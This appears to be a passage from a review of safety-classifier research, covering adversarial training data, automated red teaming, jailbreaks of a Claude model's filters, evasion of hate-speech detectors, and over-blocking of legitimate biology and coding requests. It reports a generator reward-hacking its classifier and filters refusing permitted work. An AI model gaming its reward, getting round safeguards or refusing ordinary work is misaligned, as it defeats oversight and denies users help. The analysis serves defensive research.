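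In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how well eight hate speech detectors classify machine and human text. They used simple requests to get positive or negative text about 34 groups from six language models, sometimes with a jailbreak to stop the models from refusing, and labelled 7,838 of the results by hand. All eight detectors did better on this text than on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Perspective's F1 was 0.82 on the machine text and 0.68 on the human text. For a detector trained on Vidgen and colleagues' entries, the scores were 0.83 and 0.66 respectively. Different people labelled the two collections, which may explain part of the gap, but Shen and colleagues also found that the human comments were more varied.

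The detectors did worse on text from newer models. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on text from GPT-4. Much of the fall came from false alarms, since its accuracy on harmless texts dropped from 81.5% to 46.3%. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. The best detector overall hardly declined, with its F1 falling from 0.84 to 0.82. Still, these results suggest that simple requests to a language model produce mostly easy examples, and that data from one model may be a poor guide to what the next one will write.

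### Why volume is not variety

People can also write repetitive attacks. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, some annotators reused sentence templates because they wanted the data to cover many groups, and because repeating a sentence that had fooled the classifier raised their success rate. Every copy counted as a successful attack, even though it added little information to the first.

Success rate is therefore a bad measure of how useful a batch of attacks will be. It is especially bad for machine-written attacks, because a program rewarded for each success can repeat a successful pattern far faster than an annotator can.

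Ilin and colleagues' results show what happens when volume grows without enough control. They trained a classifier with 300 million weights on public data, then added paraphrases and new queries written by language models. On ToxicChat, the test made up of real users' prompts, results peaked early:

| Machine-written examples added | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.44 |
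| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The first 100,000 examples helped a great deal, but the next 900,000 undid part of the gain. F1 on HarmBench kept rising, from 0.85 to 0.88, but that test contains only harmful requests, so a classifier can score higher just by flagging more of them.

Removing examples worked much better than adding them. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic texts that closely resembled real ToxicChat examples, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Part of this gain probably comes from matching the training data to the test data. The method also requires real examples for comparison, so human text still determined what the classifier learned.

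Sharma and colleagues had more success with scale. They measured the share of attacks that constitutional classifiers caught while holding the false alarm rate fixed, and changed three things separately:

- **Model size.** Among five sizes of classifier trained on the same amount of data, larger ones caught more attacks.
- **Amount of data.** Classifiers trained on larger portions of the synthetic data did substantially better.
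- **Number of augmentations.** Using more ways of rewriting the examples, such as translation and paraphrase, generally helped.

The last comparison used only a quarter of the training data, so using several kinds of rewriting seems to help even with a modest amount of text. That agrees with Goldzycher and colleagues' finding that 800 examples from four rounds helped far more than 800 from one.

Scale may have helped Anthropic more because its classifiers covered a single, narrow subject and written rules supplied the labels. Ilin and colleagues were trying to match several public datasets with different definitions of harm. Compared with competitors, their classifiers did worst on OpenAI's moderation test, which the researchers suspect includes kinds of harm missing from their training data. Machine-written data can cover a policy thoroughly once somebody has written that policy.

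Coverage is most valuable for cases that rarely occur naturally. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Red teaming added 512 records of agents breaking rules, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The share of examples involving faulty reporting grew 7.9 times, and the share involving failures to respond properly to incidents grew 3.2 times. Deliberate attacks can therefore fill gaps in the data, although a better-balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a better filter.

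### Training the generator to win

ALICE left the language model unchanged and adjusted only its choice of words. A more ambitious approach is to train the generator itself, so that it gets better at fooling the classifier while the classifier gets better at resisting. Ilin and colleagues tried this in two stages. The first used ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Train the small classifier and calculate its loss on every training example.
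2. Discard the 20% with the highest loss, since many of these are probably mislabelled.
3. From the rest, keep the examples with above-average loss, which are hard but learnable.
4. Fine-tune a larger language model on them and have it write 10,000 new examples.
5. Train the classifier on the new examples.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward for text $i$ was

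$$R_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the classifier's loss on that text, and the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. The generator thus earned a positive reward for any text that the classifier found harder than average.

| Training data | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus texts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
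| Plus texts after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus texts after a second round of it | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator raised the classifier's AUPRC, which is calculated across all thresholds, but lowered its F1, which depends on the threshold chosen. The classifier had probably become better at ranking texts while its scores shifted, so a new threshold might recover the lost F1. Reinforcement learning didn't improve either metric further, and a second round left both below where they started. Ilin and colleagues used only the fine-tuned generator for the version they compared with other filters, although the paper's title features reinforcement learning.

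The cause was reward hacking: the generator earned rewards in a way its designers hadn't intended. Suppose the generator is meant to write a harmless prompt but writes a harmful one. The classifier correctly gives "harmless" a probability of only 0.1, but the example is still labelled "harmless", so the loss is 2.30. The generator gets the same reward as if it had exposed a real mistake. When Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts, they found harmful ones labelled safe and safe ones labelled harmful. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator ended up writing gibberish.

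Vidgen and colleagues avoided this problem by having other people check the annotators' labels. Machine-written attacks need an equivalent check. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes one possibility, which is to train an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together, with the evaluator learning from majority-vote labels. A separate evaluator makes cheating harder, as long as the attacker can't learn to fool it.

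### Finding known attacks cheaply

Machines are better suited to finding successful examples of attacks that people already understand. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through repeated contests with the models it attacks. On a collection of prompt injections, this attacker succeeded substantially more often than human red teamers had. Anthropic's Anvil also outperformed human testers in biology.

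*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that receives a goal in plain language and writes attacks to achieve it. Training improved its performance even on goals that the researchers had kept out of the training data. A developer whose policy changes may therefore not need to retrain the attacking model for every new rule.

These comparisons measure success but leave out much of the effort and money spent to achieve it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that the average human result includes beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so it can understate what skilled attackers achieve. Automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do. They look inefficient when measured by attempts but very efficient when measured by hours. Money spent per distinct weakness found would be a fairer measure, but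 few studies report it.

Even so, the evidence for replacing people in this role is strong. Once someone has described a kind of attack, having people write thousands of variations of it is probably a poor use of their time.

### Whether machines discover new kinds

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether automated methods could discover kinds of toxicity missing from their examples. They used online comments that people had labelled with five kinds of toxicity: insults, threats, obscenity, sexual content and attacks on identity. They held out one kind at a time, gave each method 25 toxic comments of other kinds, and had it write new ones. A new comment counted as a discovery only if it fooled Perspective and belonged to the held-out kind.

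The table gives the range of results across the five kinds for three of the methods. The first swaps words for synonyms, the second uses a small language model to rewrite comments, and the third uses a large model to generate a new kind of toxicity before rewriting.

| Method | Fooled Perspective | Judged to be of the held-out kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps (WordNet) | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
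| Controlled rewriting (Polyjuice) | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Discover-Adapt | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5.0% |

No method did both more than 5.4% of the time. The methods that fooled Perspective most often tended to produce the same kinds of toxicity they had been given, like the annotators who reused a sentence that had already worked.

The middle column is less reliable than it looks. Swapping synonyms should hardly ever turn an insult into a threat, yet the language model used as a judge classified 10–34% of the synonym swaps as the held-out kind. The judge was only 76–86% accurate on a balanced sample, so many of these classifications may be wrong. Some of the original comments may also have been of the held-out kind but not labeled as such.

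A rate of 5% may be enough, because machines can write so many texts. If 5% of 10,000 texts were real discoveries, a developer would have 500 of them. The more serious objection is that the test was too easy to count as discovery. The original training data for the generator, Google's PaLM 2, surely included many threats and insults, even though the researchers left them out of its examples. It was reproducing a kind of toxicity that people had already named. It is discouraging that PaLM 2 couldn't do that reliably, but it is far behind current models, which may succeed more often.

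More recent systems have greater freedom to search. *AutoRISE* (2026) notes that researchers wrote the programs behind earlier automated attackers once and then left them fixed. It has a coding agent rewrite the program, including its structure. *AgenticRed* (2026) also evolves its attack systems and reports new attacks from one generation to the next. However, it discusses this novelty in terms of prompt diversity, and two prompts can be worded very differently while relying on the same idea.

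The best evidence that machines can find new attacks comes from *GPT-Red*, which says in a footnote that one of its attacks was "independently novel" when the system found it. This one example shows that discovery is possible, but not how often it happens. The paper also warns, in another footnote, that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

People also influence what automated attackers look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that their instructions varied widely. The study then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms in different amounts of detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to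 more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included definitions of harm.

The study had only five original sets of instructions, so it is hard to separate the effect of examples or definitions from the effect of other differences between the sets. It also measured success, not novelty. But its broader point is convincing. An automated exercise usually begins with a person deciding which harms matter, so a gap in that person's thinking can become a gap in the data. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described red teaming as a hard exploration problem, and narrow instructions limit what gets explored.

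A convincing test of discovery would give three teams the same filter to attack and the same amount of money to spend. One team would use people, one machines, and one both. Each would get the same short description of the harm and no list of techniques. Experts who didn't know which team had produced each attack would then group the successful ones by underlying idea, and count only ideas missing from a catalogue fixed before the test.

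Lal and colleagues' method of holding out one kind of attack suggests an easier first step. A developer could take attack ideas that people found in a private bounty programme after the generator's training ended, and test whether the generator produces them without help. Because the ideas were never published, they could not have been in its training data.

The full experiment should also retrain a copy of the filter on each team's attacks, then test each copy on the new attack ideas that only the other teams found. If the copy trained on machine-written attacks stopped the human team's ideas as well as the human-trained copy stopped the machine team's ideas, developers could reasonably leave most of the attacking to machines. If it missed them, human attackers would still be finding attacks that training on machine-written ones doesn't prepare the filter to stop.

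## Whether robustness must be paid for in false alarms

Any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more text. The prototype that withstood Anthropic's first bounty programme also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too many refusals for any product. Training on disguised attacks has sometimes left filters with this fault, so that they flag whatever resembles a disguise. Better training data has sometimes reduced both misses and false alarms, and some projects have seen both results. The average false alarm rate also hides much of the harm, because a few groups of users tend to receive most of the false alarms.

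### A trade-off that went away

HateCheck is useful here because it scores hateful texts and harmless lookalikes separately. Vidgen and colleagues give these results:

| Classifier | Hateful texts labelled correctly | Harmless texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 90% | 48% |
| Retrained after round 1 | 91% | 67% |
| Retrained after rounds 1 to 3 | 95% | 93% |

The original classifier correctly classified more than 67% of the harmless texts. Since it got only 60% of all the texts right, it can't have caught more than about 57% of the hateful ones. The first retraining therefore raised the share of hateful texts caught by at least 34 percentage points, but it also increased false alarms.

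The next two retrainings reduced misses from 9% to 5% and false alarms from 33% to 7%. HateCheck has roughly 1,160 harmless texts, so the number wrongly flagged fell from about 380 to about 80.

Contrast pairs are a likely reason, because the training data had none until round 2. Suppose a classifier looks only at which group a text mentions. It gives both halves of a pair the same probability $p$ of being hateful, and since one half is hateful and the other isn't, its loss on the pair is

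$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a classifier ignores the words that differ between a hateful text and its harmless counterpart, and so gives both the same probability $p$ of being hateful. Its total log loss on the pair, $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 1.39. A classifier that uses those words and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for each text has a loss of 0.21. Training on pairs therefore favors classifiers that use what is said about a group, and mentioning the group is no longer enough for a flag.

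A change in the balance of hateful and harmless text could also have cut false alarms. About 65% of the round 1 entries were hateful, so the classifier may have learned that short, invented sentences about a group are usually hateful. From round 2 on, half the entries were hateful. But the researchers gave the round 2 entries a hundred times their normal weight, so the older datasets, which were only 22% hateful, counted for less. The hateful share of the whole training mix rose from roughly 26% to 40%, which would normally produce more false alarms.

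The round 2 prompts, which overlap with HateCheck's tests, are harder to rule out as an explanation. Vidgen and colleagues never trained a classifier on the original entries without the contrast pairs, an experiment they suggest for future work. The pairs probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to them.

It may also matter that these annotators looked for false alarms as well as misses, so each retraining included corrections for both kinds of error. Dinan and colleagues' workers looked only for misses, and the classifier trained on their attacks did slightly worse on ordinary material.

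### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms in hate speech detection often fall on the people the classifier is supposed to protect. One cause is that identity terms can be more common in toxic training examples than in the training data as a whole. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments in a training set but only 0.5% of all the comments. A classifier trained on them learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, so a gay person's harmless remark about their own life could get a high score. Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing such words to make the proportions more even, which reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall.

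More generally, classifiers can confuse hateful and harmless texts that share words and phrases. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier classifier for prejudice against East Asian people in which such overlap accounted for 29% of the errors. Some of these misclassified texts were abuse aimed at other targets.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride or affection, are harder to classify because the right label depends on the speaker. One of HateCheck's tests of harmless text covers this use. Perspective got most of the texts in that test wrong, and so did both classifiers that Röttger and colleagues had trained. The final classifier's 93% is its overall score on eleven tests of harmless text, so its score on this one may be much lower.

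Biased labels contributed to false alarms on African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that people labelling tweets for widely used datasets tended to rate the dialect as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to label it offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Both studies used a program to estimate the dialect, so some tweets will be in the wrong group.

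Retraining a classifier on its mistakes can't correct this bias if the people who check its output share it. They would label a harmless tweet as offensive and count the classifier's false alarm as correct.

A different kind of adversarial training can also reduce false alarms without causing many more misses. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used a critic much like the one in OpenAI's moderation classifier, but theirs predicted a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representations. Training the classifier to make those predictions fail substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

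Misses can also be uneven across groups, because a classifier trained on hatred of a few groups may overlook the same hatred aimed at another. Vidgen and colleagues' dataset has 2,278 entries targeting Black people, 533 targeting refugees and 410 targeting Arabs. Its annotators worked from a list of 29 identities, a much broader range than many datasets cover, but the dataset still gives a classifier far more examples for some groups than for others.

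### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

The published refusal rates for constitutional classifiers have fallen enormously:

| System | Subject | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First red-teamed prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% |
| Improved version with the same rules | Same as the prototype | about 1.74% |
| 2025 version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
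| Later separate input and output classifiers | All four kinds of weapon | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | All four | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | All four | 0.036% |
| 2026 probe and classifier | All four | 0.050% |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the best evidence in this table that robustness need not bring false alarms. Sharma and colleagues kept the prototype's subject and improved the training method. When they tried a sample of the red teamers' recorded queries on the new version, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But the red teamers had designed those queries to beat the prototype, and some of them would probably have beaten the new version too if they had been able to adapt their attacks.

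The 0.38 figure is imprecise because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers. About 93% of the fall from 0.38% to the 2026 system's 0.05% had therefore happened before the design changed. People often compare only the 0.38% and 0.05% figures, which makes the new design look like the reason for the fall.

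Thresholds probably account for some of the gap between the 0.38% and 0.073% systems. For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues allowed the false alarm rate to rise by up to half a percentage point on longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and to reach 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set their later classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers the refusal rate even if the classifier is no better, but it also lets more attacks through. Nobody has published a test of both systems against the same attacks, so we can't tell how much robustness was lost, if any.

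The exchange classifier gives a cleaner comparison. It refused about half as much traffic as the separate classifiers, and red teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses in it per query. Judging the answer together with the question seems to have reduced both, although the count of weaknesses was small. The 2026 system refuses nearly 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade, and its clear advantage is that it costs much less to run.

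These rates are averages over everyone who uses the service, and they are higher for people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 version on 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry. The language model refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those from the harder, graduate-level GPQA. The filter might therefore block a research chemist every day but rarely affect a student asking about acids and bases.

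Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Some of the mistakes therefore occurred because small classifiers weren't good enough at advanced chemistry, and those should become rarer as models improve.

Other false alarms were deliberate. The developers of the 2025 input classifier instructed it to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, as well as any conversation too garbled to understand. This rule would flag someone inventing a language for a novel. A larger or better-trained classifier would flag that person too, because it would be following the same rule. Here the developers accepted false alarms in exchange for robustness when they wrote the rules.

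### Harmless rules and contrast pairs

The harmless half of a constitution works like a set of contrast pairs, but for whole subjects rather than single texts. In the constitution for chemical weapons, soap-making shares chemistry with the forbidden topics and counterfeiting shares the bad intent, so the classifier can't rely on chemistry or bad intent alone.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by leaving out one group of harmless examples at a time: ordinary chemistry, wrongdoing outside chemistry, and ordinary subjects outside chemistry. Each omission made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Every version had also trained on a fixed collection of ordinary harmless conversations, so these could not replace examples chosen to mark the boundary between harmless and harmful. Likewise, the older hate speech datasets contained plenty of harmless text, but classifiers trained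 on them still reacted to the names of groups.

The two methods differ in how close their examples come to the boundary. The two halves of a contrast pair are nearly identical, whereas Sharma and colleagues excluded harmless questions very close to the forbidden subjects from the 2025 version because they made the training data noisier. Checking may explain the difference. In the hate speech project, a second annotator checked every edited entry and experts reviewed the doubtful ones. Even so, 18 edits that should have flipped the label didn't. In a constitutional pipeline, the label comes from the rule that prompted the text. If a model is asked for a harmless question about a nerve agent and writes a dangerous one, the question can enter the training data labelled as harmless.

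Experts would therefore need to check contrast pairs for weapons research, which would be slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues do suggest, as future work, generating examples to teach a classifier where the boundary lies.

Rules are much easier to extend than pairs, because one new rule can produce thousands of examples. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless subjects that a classifier tended to block, added them to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false alarms. But someone has to notice the blocked subject first, so users with unusual needs may wait longest for a correction.

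### What a low false alarm rate means

Even a very low rate can leave most flags wrong, because harmful requests are rare. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the filter catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table treats four of the published refusal rates as if they were false alarm rates.

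| False alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 950 | about 440,000 | 0.2% |
| 1.74% | 950 | about 17,400 | 5% |
| 0.38% | 950 | about 3,800 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is enough to turn a filter that is usually wrong when it flags something into one that is usually right.

The last row can't describe Anthropic's real traffic. Its 950 correct flags alone would be 0.095% of requests, but the 2026 system refuses only 0.05% in total. If that system catches 95% of harmful requests, no more than about 530 in a million can be harmful, and the true number is probably far lower. With 100 harmful requests in a million, 95 of the 500 refusals would be correct, or 19%. With ten, fewer than 2% would be. To work out from the refusal rate how often a refusal is a mistake, we would need to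 know how common harmful requests are.

Low precision can still be a sensible choice. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Blocking the request is worthwhile when the expected cost of allowing it is higher, $p\,c_m>(1-p)\,c_f$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}$$

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests close to that threshold will be harmless. For a rude comment, the ratio might be closer to one and the threshold near 50%. A hate speech filter and a weapons filter can therefore have very different false alarm rates even if both are well made.

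Under the formula, the best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If sending the request to a weaker model harms the user a tenth as much as refusing it, the best threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%, so the filter should flag more. But the calculation adds up the harm to everyone without considering who bears it, which became a practical problem when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

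### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because the new model could do more scientific work. It said that the new filters were too broad and that it had accepted this because, according to its August announcement, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

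Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of Claude Fable 5's filters, but the rate was close to 100% for users with biology questions. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) calls the over-blocking a running joke and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

The filter also flagged work that was only loosely about biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active genes are from sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help plan a translation of salmon into another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The offer was of some use, since Patro had already translated several other programs with Opus models, but it defeated the purpose of trying the new one. Rewriting existing software is about as far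 from making a pathogen as a genomics request can get. HateCheck's harmless texts exposed the same kind of error, in which a classifier gives more weight to a subject's vocabulary than to what the person is asking for.

The effect of a flag also depended on how people reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. This also affected independent testers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a separate log entry recorded the switch, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced an answer. False alarms could therefore distort public measurements of Fable 5's capabilities.

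Anthropic's August rewrite of the filter's rules cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through far more often, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. By then, flagged requests went to the newer Opus 5, so the remaining false alarms were also less disruptive.

It is harder to tell whether the rewrite let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The miss rate can't be worked out from the 85% figure, which counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter produced 900 mistaken fallbacks and 100 correct ones, and the new filter produces 150 in total, an 85% drop. If those are 50 mistakes and 100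 correct fallbacks, no additional dangerous requests get through. If they are 90 mistakes and 60 correct fallbacks, 40 of the 100 dangerous requests now get an answer.

There is some reason to expect the new filter to miss more harmful requests. The old one blocked almost everything in its subject, so its miss rate had much more room to rise than to fall. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous side, through a margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic also says that the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The new filter is thus both more permissive and more accurate, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures. Anthropic could separate them by running the old and new filters on the same set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and publishing both miss rates next to the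 85%.

The rewrite also changed whom false alarms affected. At launch, they affected anyone with a biology question, including students and patients. Since August, they have mainly affected professionals. Fable 5 continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Professionals in these fields could do the most good with the model, and Anthropic describes biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to improve the world.

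Better training data may not help biology filters much, because legitimate research also involves pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine means growing the virus it protects against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could send the same request word for word. Anthropic also warns that capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A classifier that has only the text to go on must treat identical requests the same way, so in this area, as with reclaimed slurs, fewer false alarms mean more misses.

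Information about the user can separate the two cases. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. This could reduce false alarms without helping an anonymous attacker, as long as attackers can't get verified. It also moves some of the burden onto researchers, who have to apply and be accepted, which will probably be easier for a scientist at a well-known company than for a student or somebody working alone.

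Every user also loses some privacy, though this is a smaller harm. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false alarms. According to its help page, which now covers Fable 5.2, the company is still working to reduce false alarms.

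## Who gains as attackers and defenders keep adapting

Companies keep changing their filters after release, and people keep looking for ways past them. Supporters of repeated retraining expect each repair to make the next successful attack take more effort. Sceptics expect attackers to switch to a different method that takes about as much effort as the last. The hate speech experiments can't settle this, because the attackers were changing while their success rates fell and then levelled off. Social media platforms offer longer records, and one of Anthropic's filters was publicly attacked and repaired in 2026.

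### Evasion and ageing on social media

In 2016 Google announced software for detecting abusive comments, and some Twitter users set out to defeat it. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describes how these users replaced the names of ethnic groups with ordinary words in posts attacking those groups. The code took almost no effort to invent, but it worked only if readers knew it. Once it was public, researchers could search for the same words and list the accounts that used them.

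Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied a longer contest in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, users responded by altering the spellings of those tags. The altered spellings grew more complex over the three years and did not become rare. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used them. The blocks didn't necessarily cause this difference, because the most committed users may have been the ones who switched. Instagram was also blocking a fixed list of words, which is about the weakest defence there is.

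Classifiers also get worse without attacks, because people start talking about other things. *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier on Italian tweets about immigrants and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the time between the training and test tweets. With training data from a suitable period, it needed fewer labelled examples than an older type of classifier. *Hatevolution* later tested 20 language models and found that their results on fixed hate speech tests didn't match those on tests that took account of time. So if a platform's filter misses more hate than it did last year, attackers haven't necessarily become more skilful.

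Weapons chemistry changes more slowly than slang, so a filter for it should become outdated more slowly than a hate speech filter. It can still become outdated when models learn to do something new, because the rules about dangerous help then have to be revised.

### What became of Perspective

Google released Perspective in 2017. Within weeks, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that small edits could sharply lower a toxic comment's score while leaving it readable. Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences that negated an insult. People kept using it despite these weaknesses, and by 2021 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop.

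Google's largest published repair came five years after the first attack. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that reads text in units smaller than words and has no fixed vocabulary. Its tests included disguised text that people can still read, hate expressed with emoji, and data that differed from the training data. The new design fits the results of Gröndahl and colleagues' experiments, in which one kind of edit permanently defeated a classifier that read whole words, while classifiers that read characters recovered fully after retraining. The redesign probably made simple misspellings less effective as an attack. It did much less against coded language, which is spelled normally and depends for its meaning on what readers know.

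Google also retrained Perspective without announcing it, so researchers who scored the same text at different times could get different results. Unannounced changes may inconvenience attackers, but these also misled people who used the scores to measure toxicity.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but has less than a month left. Perspective API's notice says that Google stopped handling new usage requests after February and won't help users move to another service. The notice gives new challenges as the reason and doesn't mention attackers. From January nobody will be repairing the filter, but some of what Google learned will remain available, since Perspective API's research page lists public datasets and a competition based on about two million comments.

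### Three weeks in June

Anthropic had to repair its cybersecurity filter for Claude Fable 5 much faster. On June 9, 2026, the company launched Fable 5 and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic described Fable as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, a model the company had judged too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the filter, which sent flagged cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

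The tests before launch were encouraging. Anthropic reported that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. That shows the filter could handle published attacks, which a developer is most likely to have prepared for.

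On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

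Anthropic then tested how much the attack had given attackers. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the attack had reached only the filter's "safety margin", the requests that are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. The company was assessing its own product, but if it is right, a real jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown without giving attackers anything new.

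The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns. The main limit was a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

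A block rate of 99% protects less against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-0.99^{n}$$

or about 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated flags may draw attention. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A larger gap in the evidence is that the 99% applies to one technique, which the developers knew when they trained the classifier. Anthropic hasn't published results for related techniques that it kept out of training, or said how many more harmless requests the new filter flags. The repair clearly closed one route, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it made the next one harder to find.

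### How serious is a jailbreak?

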